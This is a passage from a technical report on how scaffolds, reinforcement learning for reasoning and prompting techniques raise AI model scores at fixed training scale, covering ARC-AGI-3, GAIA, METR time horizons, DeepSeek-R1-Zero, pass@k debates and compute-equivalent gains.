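OpenAI considers its result a correction to a faulty measurement. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex already used both of the settings it turned on. The 7.8% score therefore came from a setup that most Sol users never encountered. The human players who set the baseline could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. Under METR's guidelines for testers, a failure caused by a scaffold erasing the model's reasoning would count as spurious.

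ARC Prize had deliberately chosen the bare scaffold. Giving every model the same minimal setup prevents developers from raising scores through clever engineering, and the test then measures how a model handles something nobody prepared it for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, later said that he rejects scaffolds built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can turn on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

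By Chollet's standard, preserving Astra's reasoning removes a handicap. Giving a model a computer is harder to describe that way, because the human testers didn't have one. The computer also changes what the score measures, since a person has to use moves to find out what happens, whereas Opus 5 could sometimes test an idea in its own simulator without using any. Its score of 96.2% is therefore weak evidence that it learns as efficiently as a human, but much better evidence of what it can do for customers, who will usually run it with a computer.

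Both changes count equally towards the elicitation gap when someone tests a model for dangerous abilities, because a tester who used only the standard setup would have underestimated the model either way. The gains from fixing a scaffold end once it no longer discards useful information, while the gains from adding tools have no such obvious limit.

### Controlled comparisons

The games show how much a scaffold can matter, but only the two Astra runs come close to a controlled experiment. Jason Starace designed *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* as a controlled experiment and registered the hypotheses in advance. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each question. Built-in reasoning was off for every model.

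The first scaffold was the ReAct loop. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts, and a rater checked progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out. The gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

That 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because Anthropic's software couldn't read an error message from its own web tool. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, since the crash had nothing to do with the scaffold's design, but it may make the planner look better than it is. The crashes happened when the model had trouble fetching a web page, and questions that depend on hard-to-fetch pages are probably harder than average.

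The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor instead. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained about equally from those two scaffolds, although one used a rater and the other only planned first. The tools they shared could therefore account for much of the gain.

Comparing the two scaffolds that had the same tools gives better evidence about structure, and shows that its effect can be large and harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the study, scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its best result. A weak model that commits to a plan before looking at anything may struggle to recover.

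Starace's hypothesis that better models depend less on their scaffolds held only on the easier questions. There, excluding crashed runs, the gaps between scaffolds were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, also excluding crashed runs, they were 26, 22 and 28 points. A capable model seems to need little help with easy tasks, but it can still gain a lot on those that are hard for it. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about five points across scaffolds at either level, so the size of the effect also depends on who made the model.

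Gundlach and colleagues made a broader but less controlled comparison, using 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs most models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the particular benchmark. The specialised scaffolds usually scored higher. In the most extreme cases, they reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, which Gundlach and colleagues equate to roughly two years of falling prices. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

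The last result is limited in scope. Gundlach and colleagues stress that their findings depend on the baseline, a general-purpose scaffold that makes the model take every action by writing Python code. The specialised scaffolds may also suit their own benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere. The effects also varied. On a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, a scaffold in which the model debugs its own programs made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the questions that Starace used, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others.

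A METR comparison published in February 2026 found almost no difference between its usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and two others, Claude Code and Codex. Critics had suspected that METR's usual scaffolds understate what models can do. METR therefore measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with those it had found in its own scaffolds. It resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, no better than chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

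METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the specialised scaffolds had done much worse, and corrected the scores where a stray space or line break had disqualified a right answer. The remaining problems were mismatches between scaffold and test. Codex normally works with a person, and GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more work, although the test had no user to reply.

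### Why the effects differ so much

Most of these results fit the idea that a scaffold helps when it supplies something the model needs and lacks. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the standard setup erased the model's reasoning, and preserving it raised scores by up to 60 points. All four of METR's scaffolds could run commands, show the model the results and let it continue for millions of tokens. Claude Code and Codex added better prompts, a better file editor and to-do lists, none of which the models badly needed.

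Losing the record of a model's moves matters more than losing its reasoning. A model can use extra tokens to work out discarded reasoning again from the record of its moves, which is why more thinking closed part of Astra's gap. If the scaffold has also deleted the moves, the model can't recover that information by thinking and has to make more moves to learn it again. In Liu's terms, preserved reasoning helps a system use information it already has, while an intact record gives it information it would otherwise lack.

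The model also has to be able to use what the scaffold supplies. In Berman's setup, Opus 5 scored 96.2%, while Sol scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many moves. The best scaffold differs from model to model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. On Starace's harder questions, however, ReAct was the worst scaffold for the later Opus 4.7.

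The same explanation fits Gringras's study of safety tests, which Starace cites. Across its 62,808 trials, scaffolds made little difference to how safely models behaved once the answer format was the same. Models seldom need a tool they lack to behave safely on such tests.

This explanation's weakness is that it comes after the fact, when almost any large gain can be attributed to something missing that the scaffold supplied. Predicting which scaffold will supply it is much harder, as Starace's record shows. He expected planning first to help most on questions with attached documents, where the order of operations matters. Of the 10 combinations of model and difficulty, one matched his expectation and four showed the opposite. The one match held only when crashed runs were counted as failures.

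Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings shifted substantially on most of their benchmarks, so that a model could in principle place 20th in one scaffold and third in another. A study by Ndzomga, also cited by Starace, compared 33 scaffolds and found that the order of the models stayed fairly stable even as their scores changed. Testing with one scaffold may therefore be enough to show which of two models is better if the gap between them is wide, but it isn't enough to show whether a model can pass a fixed threshold.

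### Carrying a scaffold over to new tasks

A scaffold may work on familiar tasks because of what its designers knew about them. ARC Prize tested this by hiring researchers to build scaffolds using only three of the public games, then running them on the rest. With the new scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model had no trouble reading the screen or controlling the game, and that a hand-built strategy helps only in games it fits.

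AVO transferred more successfully. NVIDIA built it to speed up the low-level programs that run on its chips, and in one seven-day run it explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 working versions. NVIDIA then used the same memory, supervisor and main loop to play the games. It did write a new interface for them, borrowing ideas from VISTA, an earlier system that had also completed all 183 levels. AVO therefore had some preparation specific to the games, and it played only the public ones.

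There is less evidence on scaffolds that AI systems improve for themselves. One on the community leaderboard rewrites its own instructions, memory, skills and sub-agents after reviewing its games, and it scored 20.5%. Another, which evolved a team of agents with nine skills extracted from competition logs, scored 12.3%. Both scores come from the public games. Neither comes with a result for the same model in the original scaffold, so it isn't clear how much the self-improvement added.

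Berman's setup avoids the problem of transfer by carrying almost nothing over. Opus 5 builds whatever each game requires and then deletes it, so the useful part of the scaffold comes from the model. Berman concluded that stronger models should have simpler scaffolds. The evidence is mixed. AVO is more complicated and scored slightly higher, but in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, Kai (2026) replaced Berman's plain loop with one built around a description of the ideal outcome and won only 18 of the 25 games.

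### Scoring, gradual change and newer models

The scoring may exaggerate some of these gains, even though model scale stayed fixed. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit but squares each level's efficiency, so moderately efficient play scores disproportionately low.

If Astra, at maximum effort in the standard setup, finished every level equally efficiently, its score of 62.7% would mean an efficiency of √0.627, or 79% of the human's. If it instead matched the human on some levels and never finished the others, its average efficiency would be 62.7%, the same as its score. With its reasoning preserved, its efficiency is about 99% in either case. Leaving aside the small bonus for beating the human, the gain is therefore between about 20 and 36 points on a scale without the squaring, so much of it remains.

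The order of the levels magnifies gains too, since a player who gets stuck on the second level forfeits all the later ones. Take a game of five levels in which level k carries k times the weight of the first. If a model finishes each level it reaches with probability q, and always plays as efficiently as the human, its expected score is

(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15.

This is 46% at q = 0.8 and 96% at q = 0.99. A 19-point improvement on each level becomes a 50-point improvement on the game, by the same arithmetic that makes a 50-step task so sensitive to the reliability of each step.

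METR's null result is harder to attribute to scoring. The time horizon is a graded measure that draws on tasks of many lengths, so a scaffold that made the models more reliable should have lengthened it, even if the same improvement might not show up on a test of only very long tasks. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. METR thought its versions of Claude Code and Codex could do moderately better with extra prompting, for instance to discourage the model from giving up early.

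Whether these gains are gradual is mostly unknown, because nearly every study only compares results with and without a scaffold. Astra's scores rise steadily with reasoning effort in the standard setup, but nobody has published the equivalent curve for memory. A tester could easily produce one by letting the model see its last 20, 40, 80 or 160 screens and recording the score each time. OpenAI changed two settings, preserved reasoning and compaction, but reported only their combined effect, so their separate contributions remain unclear.

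Newer models recover some of the gain without the better scaffold. In the standard setup, scores on the semi-private games went from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 30.2% for Opus 5, and from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. This suggests that good scaffolds can get earlier models to scores that later models reach with worse scaffolds. The comparison doesn't show that scale alone would be enough to recover the gain, because the models differ in training as well as in size.

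Part of the reason may be that developers train their models to do what scaffolds once did for them. ARC Prize gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example. Outsiders first used it with GPT-3, OpenAI then developed it internally, and it eventually became part of the o1 model. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic may also be training Claude inside Claude Code, so that each suits the other. They can't confirm this from leaderboard data, but Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their benchmarks, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research.

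## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Prompts and scaffolds improve a model's behavior only while they are in use, but reinforcement learning can build the same behavior into the model's weights. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at using ones they already had.

### Training on checkable answers

The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, but nobody has to show the model a solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It repeats four steps:

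1. The model writes a group of G solutions to the same problem. It picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program gives each solution a reward, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average solutions more probable and those of below-average solutions less probable.

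The size of the push depends on the solution's advantage. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. With rewards of 1 and 0 and groups of 16, which is the size DeepSeek used, the formula gives these values:

| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
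|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Training reinforces a correct solution most strongly when few others in its group are correct. If all 16 solutions are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, but at a success rate of 0.1% the chance is only 1.6%.

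Two further terms keep the training stable. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of any token. The other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a full run.

The reward depends on the final answer, so every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, including tokens that were irrelevant or mistaken. Over many solutions, useful steps appear more often in correct ones, so training makes them more likely. But the method also rewards a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

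### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest early test of this training was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. They prompted the model to reason first and then answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 solutions each, for a total of more than five million solutions.

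On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Accounts written before the journal version, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%.

Differences in pretraining can't explain the gain, because both scores come from the same pretrained model. However, reinforcement learning changed the model's use of inference compute as well as its weights. Its responses grew steadily longer, and written steps add serial computation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and response length jumped. At least one of the sudden rises in the curve therefore came from a larger token budget.

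All-or-nothing scoring may also have magnified the improvement. Suppose every AIME solution takes 30 equally reliable steps and the model never corrects a mistake. The two scores would then imply that reliability per step rose from 94% to 99.2%. That is only about five percentage points, but it cuts the error rate to about a seventh. But R1-Zero learned to recheck its work, so some of its improvement may have come from recovering from errors instead of avoiding them.

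### Reliability or new ability

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt already has a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises the 5% to 70%, the model becomes 14 times as likely to be right the first time, but the untrained model would have had the same 70% chance with about 24 attempts. Such a gain improves reliability, which is very valuable to anyone who can't check 24 answers, but it needn't involve any new ability.

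R1-Zero's average scores don't show which kind of gain it made. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every AIME problem, it would have solved 93% of them within 16 attempts. If it always solved 15.6% of the problems and never the others, more attempts wouldn't have helped. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to sample both models many times on each problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128.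 In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

Training can produce this pattern by making a model use its most common approaches more often and others less. For example, a base model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If training raises the first figure to 95% but eliminates the unusual approach that the second problem needs, the second figure falls to zero. Average accuracy then rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

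One objection is that a model given many attempts could guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model did for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Programming tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible, showed the same overall pattern.

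These checks cover few of the hardest problems. According to Cheng and colleagues, Wen and others found in 2026 that the comparison between base and trained models can change if an attempt counts only when both its reasoning and its answer are correct. This is a fair correction to results on mathematics, where a lucky guess earns full credit, but it applies less to programming.

Yue and colleagues also conclude that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. That claim can hold only for a limited number of attempts, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small, and would eventually write any solution if given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. The disagreement is therefore about how rare success must be before it makes sense to say that a model lacks the ability.

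### How much the base model can do with a little help

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a solution the training makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

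The program took only about 4% of the tokens from the trained model, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Those few tokens also changed how the base model continued, and its solutions became almost twice as long, close to the length of the trained model's.

| Setup | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
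| Base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree, after "Alright" | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. That part of the improvement was an elicitation gap that a one-word prompt could have closed. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, versus 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later tokens borrowed from the trained model.

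This is the strongest recent evidence that the base model already has most of what it needs, since it could carry out nearly every step of a successful solution. Whether it could also choose well between steps is less clear, because the borrowed tokens came from a trained model that the program queried at every position. Using the base model's own top choices at the same positions added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright". The experiment also explains a nine-point gain in a small model, but R1-Zero's 62-point gain may have involved more.

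The hybrid kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that reinforcement learning discards some useful approaches that it could have kept without losing much accuracy.

### Problems that the base model never solved

Standard reinforcement learning gives a model no signal on a problem when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why ordinary training tends to stay within the base model's range, since the problems that most require new reasoning are the ones with no successful solution to reinforce. Going further requires extra structure, such as a curriculum of easier problems that leads up to the hard ones.

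*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of training that went further. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots. The researchers invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never produced a fully correct program in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. After training, it solved nearly all of them.

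Ordinary training failed because every reward was zero, so the researchers first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. With this partial credit, the model learned to produce a complete solution very occasionally. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test, and the model eventually mastered the problem family.

The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. At that rate, it would need around 20,000 attempts at a typical puzzle to have a 99% chance of solving it. In the earlier example, 24 attempts were enough to match the trained model. If "reliability" describes both gains, the term is too broad to explain either.

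A curriculum could replace the partial credit, but only if it taught a relevant skill. Practice on colour-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the target family, which also involves finding patterns, while practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. On a harder family, even training with partial credit produced no complete solutions.

DELTA also tests whether a trained model can combine skills. Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as moving containers and gravity. The trained model solved 60–70% of some problems that combined two features it had only practised separately, compared with almost none before training. But it scored near zero on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat exactly. Sun and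 colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because a model can join pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new line of argument.

Other evidence comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. Sun and colleagues report that the longer training let the model solve more problems on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. But the training data mixed many kinds of problem, so it is hard to tell what the model learned and why.

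In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in one set of experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. First-attempt accuracy usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, first-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming test.

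They also sampled 16 solutions from each model for each of 240 questions and compared the strategies used. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Training may have produced new strategies, but 16 samples are too few to be sure, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from them 44% of the time.

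Their theory shows that pass@k can rise without any new strategy. If training increases the chance of choosing a rare but valid approach from 0.01% to 1%, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to 92%. Pass@k depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k tries, so small changes in how often it chooses rare approaches can raise or lower the score.

The results are easier to reconcile if "the base model's range" means what the model can do in a realistic number of attempts. On standard mathematics problems, which resemble much of what models see in pretraining, reinforcement learning has mainly increased reliability, sometimes making rare solutions less likely. On unfamiliar problems with useful intermediate rewards, it has taken models from no observed success to near-perfect scores. The evidence doesn't show that the gains on unfamiliar problems require reasoning steps the base model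 could never have taken. But a tester who sampled the base model 128 times per puzzle would have seen no sign of what the trained model could do.

Training on a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, can add abilities more directly. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero. The distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they plotted. Its pretraining hadn't changed, but its new reasoning patterns came from a much larger model, so its gain partly reflects the larger model's scale.

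### Smooth curves and sudden success

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, gives the best evidence that gains from this training can be gradual and predictable. The S-shaped curve it fits has the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B sets how steep the curve is.

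An S-curve can describe either a slow climb or something close to a jump, depending on its steepness, B. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times as much if B is 1 but only 3 times as much if B is 4. The evidence that the gains are predictable comes from a run in which Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

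They measured average accuracy over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. As in the cup game, such an average can rise smoothly even if individual problems go from almost never to almost always solved within a short stretch of training.

A change in method can move the ceiling suddenly. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A forecaster who had fitted the curve to the old method would have predicted that method's later scores well but missed the improvement.

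Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports smooth curves. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and performance on new problems improved smoothly too. The growth in pass@16 suggests that the model was not losing variety, but it is weak evidence about what happens at hundreds of attempts, where Yue's base models pulled ahead. Meta did, however, observe what it calls a phase transition in the length of the model's reasoning. The model first reasoned for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens because the training penalised long reasoning, and then lengthened its reasoning again.

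The DELTA experiments, by contrast, showed sudden gains. After the switch to the strict reward, the share of Manufactoria puzzles that the model solved stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply towards 100%. On the bouncing-ball problems, the share stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%. Researchers call this pattern grokking, a word first used for small networks that memorised their training examples and only much later began to handle new ones.

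The scoring accounts for part of the contrast, because a program counted as a success only if it passed every test. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking looks abrupt at least under particular metrics, such as accuracy, and recommends looking for measures that show the steady improvement underneath. The share of tests passed is an obvious measure to try, but it predicted success poorly here. During the warm-up, it rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, while complete solutions remained below 0.01%. It also rose and stalled on the harder family that the model never learned to solve, so it could not by itself have shown which of the two families the model was about to learn.

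The training method can produce a plateau and a rapid rise even without a hidden threshold. Consider a toy model in which a single number, θ, controls the chance p of choosing an approach that works:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

If the groups are large, the advantage formula makes θ grow at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The chance of success then grows at a rate proportional to

(p(1 − p))^(3/2).

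The success rate p rises very slowly when it is close to zero, because successes are too rare to teach the model much. Of the time p takes to go from 0.1% to 90%, 63% passes before it reaches 1%, 21% between 1% and 10%, and only 16% between 10% and 90%. Groups of 16 make the plateau even longer, since most of them contain no success when p is near zero.

In this toy model, the success rate increases tenfold during the long plateau. A tester who took several thousand samples at each stage could detect this increase and predict the later rise. A chart of average accuracy over a few hundred attempts would look flat.

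*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for training on a mixture of short and long problems. While the model gets almost no reward on the long problems, training on the shorter ones keeps improving its internal features, even after its scores on the shorter ones have stopped rising. Once it starts to solve longer problems, it masters them quickly. The theorem describes a simplified setting, but it suggests why a model may make useful progress while its score stays flat.

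How smooth a curve is therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. Khatri's 1,000 mathematics problems vary in difficulty and in the methods they need, so the rises on individual problems average into a smooth curve. Puzzles from one Manufactoria family depend on one key strategy, and a model that discovers it can suddenly solve all of them. Sun and colleagues warn that large mixed benchmarks hide these sudden gains and recommend tracking the hardest problems separately. A smooth average is good evidence that a developer can forecast the average, but much weaker evidence about when a model will learn a particular skill.

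### How large the training has become

It was reasonable to attribute the first reasoning models' gains to something other than scale. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that, for a time, reasoning training offered gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost.

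The share also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic operations. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, because they spend much of the time generating solutions one token at a time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15–35% during pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, R1-Zero's share would be roughly 2% in arithmetic operations, about half its share in GPU-hours.

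Developers then expanded this stage of training quickly. OpenAI used more than 10 times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, the improvements over those 18 months came from post-training, nearly all of them at fixed pretraining scale.

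Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The article says this is now true of leading developers in general, but it is a marketing company's blog post, and the Cursor disclosure doesn't support so broad a claim. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that public data on the scaling of reinforcement learning are limited, and that developers have probably learned to use the compute more efficiently since o1 and o3.

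The results of reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining scale. In Khatri's experiments, a larger model reached a higher ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies models that play chess, finds that the loss at the end of pretraining predicts performance after reinforcement learning. Better pretraining makes good solutions more likely to appear among the samples, so reinforcement learning has more of them to reinforce. Chess has an exact check for every move, so the relationship may be less consistent for other kinds of reasoning.

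If scale includes all training compute, the extent to which these gains occur at fixed scale depends on how much compute reinforcement learning uses. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total training compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase would more than triple that total, and a developer could no longer get the improvement from an existing model with little extra compute.

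## Expressing a jump as an equivalent amount of training compute

A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the amount of extra pretraining compute that would improve a model as much as the technique does. Researchers can use it to compare prompts, tools, scaffolds and reasoning training in a single unit, and to argue that sudden gains at fixed scale are just another form of scaling.

### How to calculate the gain

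Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
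4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that scores on some test follow the S-curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − m))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and 1.5 is the slope per factor of ten. A model that scores 18% sits one unit to the left of m, so it would need ten times the compute to reach 50%. If a new prompt takes it from 18% to 50%, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain on this test is ten.

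The same tenfold gain would take a weak model only from 1% to 4%, and a strong one from 82% to 95%. Measured in percentage points, the prompt would look far more valuable for the middle model than for the other two.

The result depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.5, going from 18% to 50% would be equivalent to using more than 1,000 times the compute, and with a slope of 3, only about three times. A huge compute-equivalent gain can mean that a technique is powerful, or just that extra pretraining barely helps on that test.

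Expressing a gain as equivalent training compute can cancel the distortion from an all-or-nothing score, because the score magnifies gains from scale just as it magnifies gains from a prompt. In the 50-step task, clearer instructions raised reliability per step from 97% to 99% and success from 22% to 61%. If a model with 20 times the training compute reached 99% per step under the old instructions, it would also reach 61% success, so the instructions would be worth a 20-fold increase in compute on either measure. The two measures are certain to agree only when one fully determines the other. Accuracy and edit distance, for example, could give different compute equivalents.

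### Estimates for prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it, preferably from the same family. On GSM8K, for instance, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about nine times the compute. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore improved the smaller model's GSM8K performance at least as much as using about nine times the training compute would have.

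| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | None to over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
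| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 to over 67 | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences | None to over 3,900 | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied improved results on at least one test by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, so many people could afford to improve a model that only a few companies could train. This is one reason they want a safety buffer in tests for dangerous abilities.

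The largest figure comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. It is one of the least informative figures because it measures how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training aimed to improve. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests.

The method also tends to overestimate gains. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest ratio they found on each test, and researchers who propose a technique are likely to choose tests on which it does well. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the value of chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, they got factors of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a mathematics test, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without the prompt, so the result was meaningless.

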